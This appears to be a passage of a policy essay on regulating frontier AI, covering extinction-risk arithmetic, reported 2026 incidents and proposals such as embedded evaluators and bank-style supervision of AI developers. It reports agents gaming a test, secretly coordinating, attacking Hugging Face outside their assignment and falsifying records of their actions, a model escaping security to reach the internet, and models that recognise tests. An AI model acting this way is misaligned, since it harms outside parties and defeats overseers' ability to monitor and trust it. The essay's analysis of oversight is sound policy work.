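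Researchers can count smaller incidents, but the rate depends heavily on what they divide by. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought the model might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later discovered a fourth and widened the search to 481 million transcripts of many kinds, which turned up no others as serious, so the rate fell to one in 120 million. Most of those transcripts presumably gave the model little opportunity to attack anyone, so the lower rate isn't very reassuring. Neither rate shows how likely a much worse incident is.

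Forecasters disagree too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to human survival. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, people with good records of predicting world events, and 3% among specialists in AI risk. Spread evenly over the years, these come to about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,600 a year, or 390,000 and 3 million expected deaths annually. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap between the groups. The tournament also ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so both groups were judging a much less capable technology.

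A law to reduce the risk of extinction has to rely on things officials can observe, such as what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold and whether its developer can shut it down. It can't usefully order developers to keep the chance of extinction below a certain number, because nobody can check whether they have complied.

The burden of proof also matters more when the danger is extinction. A clinical trial can eventually settle a dispute over a drug, but neither the state nor the developer could prove its case about extinction. Lawmakers therefore largely decide the outcome when they choose who has to prove what.

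### Should anyone count expected deaths?

Some people reject expected-death calculations because they give too much weight to wild guesses. Somebody could claim that chess programs have a one-in-a-billion chance each year of killing everyone, which comes to eight expected deaths, and demand a regulator for them, and no one could disprove the claim. If any story about extinction counts, however far-fetched, whoever tells the most frightening one will shape policy.

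This is a good reason to ignore probabilities with no evidence behind them. It is a weaker reason to ignore a probability of 1 in 10,000, since people wear seat belts and buy insurance against risks of about that size. The main disagreement is over whether the evidence about AI supports a figure that high.

Others think the arithmetic makes extinction look less bad than it is. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and civilization might last for a very long time. Some people doubt that failing to create future people is a loss to anybody, but the deaths of 8 billion living people are reason enough to prevent extinction.

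Legislators also need to know how much a particular rule would reduce the risk. US transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million when judging safety rules. Suppose an AI rule costs Americans $5 billion a year. At that value, the rule justifies its cost if it prevents about 385 American deaths a year, which is equivalent to lowering the yearly chance of extinction by about 1 in 900,000.

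That test is so easy to pass that it can justify almost any rule. A rule might increase the risk, for instance by moving development to a country with careless laboratories, and nobody can measure a change of 1 in 900,000 in either direction. The arithmetic is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it barely helps us choose between two policies unless someone can explain why one would make a catastrophe less likely.

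### Mythos Preview's software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

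Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated as high or critical and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved that rating. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, 75 had been patched.

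In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches odd and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's experience suggests that Mythos was an advance, though. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. But the figures don't show how much effort Mozilla put into each search.

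Anthropic gives several reasons for the small number of patches, including that many reports were recent and that volunteers were overloaded. Some volunteers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic also says a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, but that average presumably leaves out flaws nobody has fixed yet, which would make patching look faster than it is.

These results are strong evidence of the model's capability but little evidence of what it would do on its own. Anthropic describes it finding and exploiting flaws in every major operating system and browser when a user directed it to. The danger here is to public safety rather than to humanity, because people can patch software and restore damaged systems. The harm could still be severe if attackers exploit flaws faster than volunteers can patch them.

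### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Mistakes in the test made some exercises impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 had discovered a way to exchange messages. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack.

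Agents with impossible tasks were apparently trying to get a passing score by cheating, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. They could already produce the right answers but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

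The way the agents organized is more worrying than their motive. One agent took charge of several projects and handed out about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assignment. They also researched how to falsify records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

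A University of Sydney article rejects the claim that a superintelligence is emerging and calls the hack a gross failure of security governance at OpenAI. It says the models found security loopholes because that was the best way to pass the test. METR's findings on motive fit that explanation well, and the article is right that the term "rogue agent" can become an excuse for OpenAI.

But a harmless motive makes the incident only slightly less worrying. If agents will attack a company to pass a test, they may do something worse to complete a more important task. Amodei fears that by some time between March and September 2027, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be among the worst accidents in history, but it could still count as a danger to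 public safety rather than to humanity if people regained control.

METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to read that it left most of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The team also didn't find out why so many of the swarm's runs ended early on July 12. This gap matters because anyone judging whether society could stop a stronger swarm would want to know whether people stopped this one or it ended for another reason.

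### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute ran the test in which Mythos 5 attacked real people. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

The institute was partly to blame. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. A faulty prompt also led some agents to conclude that they couldn't finish the task by permitted means. But in some runs Mythos 5 broke the rules even though it had the instructions it needed. One agent left public messages inviting other agents to cooperate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created.

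The attacks failed, and the institute found no evidence of real harm. Its staff contained the incident within about an hour of noticing strange network traffic on July 28, but the behavior had begun on July 25. A human maintainer refused the malicious code. The institute admits that in several cases the attack failed only because people were vigilant.

The follow-up experiments give the best evidence about intent. Järviniemi and colleagues put seven models back into simulated versions of the situation and asked them directly whether attacking would hurt anyone. Six often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. Written reasoning about harm appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model.

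Nothing here suggests that the models wanted to hurt people. They apparently failed to use a judgment they could state correctly when asked. A regulator who interviewed such a model about its values could get all the right answers and learn little about how it behaves during a long, difficult task. The experiments show that the fault exists, but the institute can't yet say how often it would occur outside its tests.

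### Is it already too late to wait?

People who want the strictest rules now can point to warnings that have come true. ControlAI, which published its licensing brief by May 2025, also wanted a ban on AI systems that escape their designated environments, improve other AI systems or surpass human intelligence in general tasks. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, and in September Amodei wrote that AI's ability to build the next generation of AI was driving drastically faster progress.

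Their best argument is that passing a law and setting up an agency can take years, so if the danger could arrive within a year or two, a government that waits for proof will regulate too late. A stronger model might also not give a clear warning, because it might hide its intentions until people could no longer stop it.

But these incidents don't show that extinction is near. Even if the danger is grave, licensing may not contain it, because the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling.

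### Is it a public-safety matter for now?

In June, Amodei still treated frontier AI as a danger to public safety, but he thought biological risks might soon follow the hacking risks, and serious risks from autonomous AI might come shortly after. The advantage of this position is that the rules can address dangers people have already seen, such as hacking.

By September Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, and the Hugging Face incident was one of his two reasons. This somewhat supports his June argument, because a warning came before any disaster and helped change at least one powerful person's mind. But Amodei can change his company's policy quickly, whereas the plan depends on legislatures, and none had reacted nearly as fast.

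### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to plan around superintelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they analyze AI as a technology like others before it. They want governments to reduce uncertainty about its risks and make society more resilient. They argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence will make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

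*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, develops the argument about policy. Its case is that trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defenses across society. This is a strong argument for hacking and biological weapons, because patched software and better disease surveillance protect people regardless of who built the model. But Project Glasswing shows that resilience is hard to achieve, since finding software flaws was much faster than getting people to fix them.

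Downes lists three features that make an intervention "extraordinary" in this argument: it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, it limits the liberty of people who aren't directly responsible, and it bypasses normal government. Drug approval has at least the first feature, but few people now find it extraordinary. The main objection to resilience, Downes notes, is that it needs action from many more people.

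*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the reasoning behind the label. AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that doesn't mean AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and haven't tried to put probabilities on it. They could be right about the median and still leave room for a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, just as a homeowner can expect no fire this year and still buy insurance. Their better argument is that drastic controls also do harm, which matters whatever the probability of catastrophe.

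Some critics go further and call talk of extinction misleading. The American writer Lind (2026) argues in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* that there is no "one" AI and that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with the threats. Lind notes that President Trump and Lina Khan, a former antitrust regulator who agrees with Trump on little else, both said in September that the authorities could use laws they already had. Khan said prosecutors can already charge companies and their chiefs for releasing dangerous products. This is useful advice about public safety, but it doesn't help with extinction, which would leave no one to prosecute. Lind would presumably say extinction isn't coming.

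Newport's *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* adds that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do. People who think superintelligence is possible can share that worry. The normal-technology view also doesn't justify leaving AI companies unregulated. As the legal review site Jotwell points out, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

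### National security is a separate question

Governments also worry about which country will have the best AI. Amodei wrote in June that a nation three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He wants democracies to share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. A model could give a country this large a military advantage without being likely to cause an accident or threaten humanity's survival.

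Concern about national security can lead to opposite policies at home. ControlAI calls superintelligence a threat to national security and wants to stop it. The LessWrong post agrees that AI isn't normal, but concludes that the West must keep control of the technology and not slow down its defenses. When politicians call AI a matter of national security, they may fear the technology itself or a rival who has it. Export controls mainly address the fear of a rival, and do nothing to prevent an American developer from losing control of its own model.

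### What should trigger stricter control?

Amodei's June essay doesn't say what event would show that the time for harsher measures had come. The four tests suggest some candidates.

| Observation | Why it matters | Had it happened by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer can't shut down copies of its own model | Recovery may be impossible | No publicly known case |
| A model enables an untrained person to make a pathogen that spreads easily and has no treatment | The harm may have no limit | No publicly known case |
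| AI does most of the work of building its successor, and staff can't check that work | People may not be able to correct mistakes in time | Partly; AI speeds up the work, but staff still review some of it |
| Evaluators can't tell whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test | Warnings may not appear | Partly |
| Agents attack outsiders without permission | Developers have incomplete control | Yes |

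On the fourth point, Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of some experiments because it recognized simulations too often for them to trust the results.

An unauthorized attack is a good reason for stricter testing and better containment, but not for nuclear-style controls, because such attacks have already happened several times with little damage. Losing the ability to shut a model down would be far more serious, but waiting for that to happen in the real world could be fatal. The trigger for nuclear-style controls should be a controlled test in which a model keeps itself running despite its developer's efforts to shut it down, together with evidence that it sometimes ignores instructions, which the incidents of 2026 provide.

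A trigger also has to leave enough time to respond. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every d months and the government needs L months to act. The alarm then has to go off when the ability has reached this fraction of the dangerous level:

2^(−L/d)

If the ability doubles every six months and a new law takes two years, Congress has to start when the ability is at one-sixteenth of the dangerous level. At that point the danger will look remote, and many legislators will reasonably hesitate. If Congress has already passed the law and officials need only three months to put it into force, they can wait until the ability reaches about 70% of that level. So the most useful early step may be to write the strict rules and the conditions for using them. Somebody other than the developer should judge whether those conditions have been met, since the developer would lose money if they had.

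### Moving too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can still change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Amodei cites this Collingridge dilemma as a reason not to regulate too early, but it is at least as good an argument against waiting. If the danger is to humanity, society might never get the knowledge it was waiting for.

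Imposing strict controls too early can lead to more deaths by delaying medical advances. Suppose the controls halved the yearly chance of extinction, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, which would prevent 400,000 expected deaths a year. About 60 million people die every year, so if the controls delayed advances that would have prevented just 1% of those deaths, the delay would cause 600,000 deaths a year, more than the controls prevented. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 1,000 to begin with, halving it would prevent 4 million expected deaths a year, far more than the delay would cause. People who disagree about strict controls often disagree about the chance of extinction and the number of deaths from delay, and neither is well known. Amodei feels the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

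Strict rules can also keep defenders from using the best tools. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself during the attack and turned to Chinese ones. The Trump administration had made the American companies limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. Verified access for defenders would reduce this problem, and Anthropic introduced three levels of such access in October.

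A slowdown may also achieve little if it comes too soon. Amodei argues that pausing in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous agents from the models of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models show many of the faults that researchers need to understand.

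If the danger is to public safety, regulating too late may mean thousands or even millions of deaths before governments adopt better rules, but if the danger is to humanity, there may be no chance to fix the rules afterward. This is a reason to accept some false alarms. Their number still has to be limited, because a government that keeps imposing controls for disasters that don't happen will find it harder to persuade people the next time.

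Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse. A government can lift a licensing rule more easily than it can retrieve published weights, which favors acting somewhat early. But governments don't always give up powers quickly. The US government kept its monopoly on owning fissile material for 18 years. Strict AI controls should therefore expire after a fixed period unless Congress votes to keep them.

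## Supervising the developer instead of the product

OpenAI was running a test of its own, not serving a customer, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that checking the finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Rules for cars, aircraft and drugs mostly concern what reaches the customer. The law leaves manufacturers fairly free until a product is nearly ready for sale, since a half-built car can't do much harm outside the factory. But an AI model with an internet connection can do much harm outside the company developing it, even when it is only half-finished.

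### Internal deployment

A developer's employees may use a version of a model with fewer safeguards than customers would get, and they may let it work on the company's most valuable projects, including the next model. A main concern in *AI Behind Closed Doors* is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. A scheming model could sabotage the training of its successor or run copies of itself on the company's computers without permission.

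Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best models to themselves. A model that speeds up AI research can help the leading company extend its lead, and outsiders may know very little about the most capable systems. In July 2026, Anthropic was already using its most capable model only internally. Its August risk report calls this model "Model 2" and rates it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

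Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November. The pause protects the public from misuse. But if the law applied only at release, the pause would also keep the company's strongest models outside the regulator's oversight while employees continued to use them.

California's SB 53 regulates internal use lightly. Large developers must send the state summaries, every three months by default, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they don't need permission for that use. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company had adopted a compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

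### Test flights, drug trials and pathogens

Aircraft and drug regulators do oversee some of what happens before a product is sold. The certificate that lets a company test-fly a new aircraft requires the pilot to fly over open water or sparsely populated land, away from heavy air traffic, and forbids carrying paying passengers. A drug company needs the FDA's clearance before it gives an experimental drug to anyone.

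AI developers could copy the rule on test flights by running risky tests on computers with no outside connection. The UK AI Security Institute instead tested Mythos 5 with internet access switched on.

But these rules start with the first flight or the first human dose, so nobody needs the FAA's permission to design a wing. An AI model can already be dangerous at the equivalent of the design stage, and it may also be helping to design its successor.

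Rules for dangerous pathogens apply even to laboratories that never plan to sell anything. *AI Behind Closed Doors* pays particular attention to these rules and to those for new chemicals and pesticides, because harm in these areas can spread quickly and irreversibly, as it might with AI. The US government keeps a list of several dozen pathogens and toxins called select agents. A laboratory must register before it may hold one, and the FBI checks the background of each person who will have access. The laboratory must also write safety and security plans, accept inspections, and report any theft, loss or release. Some experiments need separate approval, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it.

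In 1995 an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists ordered plague bacteria by mail from a laboratory supplier. The law Congress passed the next year covered transfers of dangerous pathogens but not possession. Congress extended the rules to possession only after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was an Army laboratory scientist with authorized access to anthrax, but he died before any trial.

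An AI law could use most of these rules. It could require developers to register, limit which employees and AI agents have access to their strongest models, and ask for approval before certain experiments. The list of organisms is harder to copy. Officials know what belongs on it largely because those organisms have already made people or animals ill. A new AI model isn't on any list, and its developer may not know what it can do until training is well under way. A regulator who wants to catch a dangerous model early therefore has to watch the companies that develop new models.

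### How bank supervision works

Bank regulators already supervise companies this way. They continually check whether a bank understands and controls its risks, but they don't approve each loan.

A large American bank sends its regulators some figures every day and others weekly, monthly or quarterly. A team that works only on that bank reads them, meets managers regularly, and asks how they became comfortable with a decision. It also chooses a few subjects each year to examine in depth. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Some agencies keep staff permanently in banks' offices, though British regulators generally don't.

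Bank supervisors can demand almost any internal document, but neither they nor the bank may normally publish the findings. Confidentiality makes managers somewhat more willing to discuss problems, and it keeps depositors from panicking over a weakness that the bank is fixing.

When supervisors find a problem, they usually begin by telling the bank privately to fix it by a certain date. If it doesn't, they can issue a legally binding order, impose fines, restrict the bank's business or remove its managers. Banks know this, so most private requests never lead to orders.

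This approach suits frontier AI in several ways. Only a few companies are at the frontier, so the government could afford a team for each. Supervisors can ask about a new risk in the week it appears, while a fixed list of requirements may take years to change. Supervision is also harder to game than a standard test, because the company doesn't know what the supervisors will ask next.

Bank supervisors can estimate how safe a bank is by comparing its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, with the risks it has taken. Anyone supervising an AI company would lack this large advantage, because nobody has a comparable number for one.

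Supervision can also fail when supervisors know about the problems. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had seen many of the weaknesses but hadn't pushed the bank hard enough to fix them. Customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. An AI company's problems could get worse at least as fast, so a supervisor would need to be able to issue orders within hours.

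### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at American nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two per site. The plant's owner must give them office space and immediate access. Employees are not allowed to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, to keep inspectors from getting too friendly with the people they inspect.

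Physical presence matters in a building full of pumps and valves, but most of the evidence about an AI model is in logs, code and test results, which a supervisor can read remotely if the company's security allows it. The ban on warnings may be more useful for AI, because a supervisor who can search the logs without asking first will see how the company behaves when it isn't expecting an inspection.

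Inspectors on site can still miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving less than half an inch of lining to hold in the cooling water. Resident inspectors had been there throughout, but the plant's staff had given the commission false information about their own inspections.

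### Regulating the company rather than the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, July 2025) makes the legal case for supervising large AI developers instead of their products. American law already treats banks and insurers this way, because their products are risky and change quickly. The law would identify large developers by something like their yearly spending on AI research and development. Ball worked on the paper before he joined the White House science office.

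They accept that every threshold is a rough proxy for danger, but think a compute threshold is a poor one. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, improved partly by spending more time on each question, which doesn't count as training computation. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP limit in SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, but could beat many frontier models at coding. In December 2026, seventeen months after the paper appeared, Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models confirmed the general warning.

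Even counting the operations is difficult. Legislators would have to decide whether to count the computation one model uses to write training data for another, and whether to count a training run that failed and had to start again. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a regulated model that discovers a much more efficient design, which the company then uses to train a powerful new model below the threshold. Legislators could settle each question, but California and New York might settle them differently, and developers would have a reason to stay just under the threshold. With a spending threshold, officials can check the company's accounts instead.

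A law aimed at the company can also cover risks that aren't properties of a model, such as a disloyal employee sabotaging safety systems or someone stealing a research secret. It also lets officials gather evidence while a model is still in training, before anyone knows which of its properties are dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan see this as perhaps the main job of AI regulation for now. They leave open how strict the rules should be, and they would keep some rules on models and uses.

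One objection is that a small company could build something dangerous. Suppose training a model with a certain ability costs $1 billion today and algorithms become six times as efficient each year. Three years later, reproducing that ability would cost about $4.6 million, even if chips got no cheaper. A spending threshold would cover the first developer to reach the ability but miss nearly all the later ones. Supervising large developers therefore helps find new dangers but does little to contain old ones. Published weights make containment even harder, because the people running the model may have no connection with the company that trained it.

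Some other problems seem easier to solve. A company could split itself up to stay below the threshold, but the law can add up the spending of companies under common control. If supervising a company that spends heavily on harmless AI would be pointless, officials could exempt it. But the power to grant exemptions is risky, because a government with wide discretion over five or ten companies can reward its friends. After the export controls of June 2026, AI companies have reason to worry about that.

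### From certification to a speed limit

Amodei changed his proposal twice in about six months. In June he wanted testing and auditing modeled on aircraft certification. In September, after the Hugging Face attack and a sharp acceleration in AI research, he asked for a slower pace and for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its models and how it trains them. Amodei cited bank supervisors as the precedent.

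In November he turned this into principles for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes in more detail:

1. Risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as at release.
2. Mandatory tests and audits by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block both releases and internal training.
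3. Embedded evaluators in every frontier company.
4. A waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Thresholds that stop a company from training or deploying more capable models unless safety and security have improved to match.

He also wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

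The waiting period is the newest idea, and simple arithmetic shows what it would do. Suppose research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one. If the company has to wait W days before using the new model for research, and the next model takes longer than that to develop, the wait delays it by:

W × (1 − 1/s) days

| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
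|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule slows a company's research only a little when a new model is slightly better, and more when the model greatly speeds up research, which is when a government would most want a delay. It also limits the number of rounds of self-improvement a year, however fast research becomes, to about 26 with a 14-day wait and four with a 90-day wait.

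Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He says the company may lengthen the period later. By the arithmetic above, 14 days is mostly a trial of whether a company can keep a new model out of its own research at all. That will be difficult because safety work is exempt and often resembles ordinary research. Somebody inside the company would have to see which model did which job, so the speed limit depends on the embedded evaluators.

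Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January, and moved over 100 technical staff to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. OpenAI had delayed training in September because an internal model got around security measures and reached the internet without authorization.

The aircraft comparison still applies. The second principle includes tests, audits and the power to block a release, and the other four mostly deal with what happens before a model is ready for those tests. Aviation itself combines the two approaches. The FAA certifies aircraft designs and also assigns inspectors to each airline to oversee its flying and maintenance year after year.

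The limit on pace is the main departure from product regulation. The FAA doesn't limit how quickly Boeing improves its aircraft. The fifth principle is closer to the rule that a bank must hold more capital if it wants to make riskier loans. An AI company would have to improve safety before it could increase capability. Officials can calculate a capital requirement, but they would have to judge case by case whether safety had kept up with capability, and developers would dispute each judgment.

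### What outside reviewers have found

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how embedded evaluation works in practice. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned behavior. This was a fairly light review under older terms. The three reviewers read only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could veto or redact what they wrote, though it did neither.

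Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

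This is uncomfortable for a regulator, because a model that is safe only because its abilities are limited stops being safe when they improve. It also supports the case for access, because the reviewers would have overrated Anthropic's monitoring without the private examples.

By then METR had begun working under better terms. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic gave six METR staff desks, company hardware and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic also gave up any veto over publishing METR's risk analysis.

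METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up that AI gave its research as significant but less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and adding that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public report was more confident than the company's own analysis supported, and nobody outside the company would have known that without METR.

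Readers still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. But METR could share its main conclusions and describe what had been redacted.

Anthropic's reason is fair, and bank supervisors keep secrets too. But a bank supervisor who finds something alarming in a confidential file can order the bank to act, while METR can only inform the public, who can't see the file.

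OpenAI has taken a smaller step by signing agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the assessors good choices but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommended similar steps across the industry.

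### Can an evaluator without legal power do the job?

Karpf thinks embedded evaluators will fail unless the state backs them. Bank supervisors work inside banks because the law requires it, and a bank knows it may face heavy fines if it ignores them. He also notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the salary to apply for one eventually. If evaluators earn as much as the employees, the money may come from investors in the company. He expects evaluators to be captured or outmatched, and compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts.

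Gyges (2026) applies the objection to METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, saying that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants.

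Written standards for independence have gaps as well. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published minimum conditions for outside evaluations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the forum's employment check misses people who recently worked for the developer or have a job offer from it. The standard also can't do much about an evaluator who softens a report in the hope of being invited to do the next one.

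The best reply to Karpf is that both of Amodei's essays also call for a law requiring embedded evaluators. The voluntary version is a trial, and it has already produced something useful, since METR publicly questioned Anthropic's figures while working in its offices. But that is only one case, Anthropic was on its best behavior, and the company could still end the arrangement after a review it disliked.

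Requiring evaluations by law wouldn't be enough, as Karpf's own example shows. Federal law already required Enron to have its accounts audited. But Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. After the scandal, Congress banned auditors from selling most such services to the companies they audit, required the lead audit partner to rotate every five years, and created a board to inspect auditing firms. An AI law would need similar rules about who chooses the evaluators and who pays them. It could also copy the rule that bars senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave, from taking a job at a bank they supervised.

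*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear way to escalate concerns. Companies could adopt all of this voluntarily, but escalation has to end with someone who can overrule the chief executive. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, which makes the warning more credible.

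Government supervisors can also become too deferential. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its examiners had missed so much before the financial crisis. He found that they were reluctant to challenge the banks and tended to seek consensus until their concerns had faded. An AI supervisor's staff would face the same temptation, and the gap between their pay and that of the people they supervise would be even larger than in banking. Congress could let the agency pay more than ordinary government salaries, as it does for bank regulators, but it still wouldn't match Anthropic's salaries. The agency would have to rely on its legal power to make developers' employees answer its questions.

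## One model under four regimes, and what US lawmakers propose

Suppose an American company with $2 billion a year in AI revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. About 10,000 H100 chips, running at 40% of full speed, could do this in three months. The model turns out to be very good at finding software flaws. The company's engineers use it for two months, partly to help build the next model, before it is offered online. Six weeks later, a customer gets around the safeguards and uses the model to break into several hospitals' computers. Soon afterwards, an intruder copies the weights.

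The company is invented, but the model's size is realistic, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. The model is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but below California's threshold of 10^26. So the company would have to run safety tests and report incidents if it sold the model in the EU, while California's frontier AI law wouldn't apply.

### From training to theft

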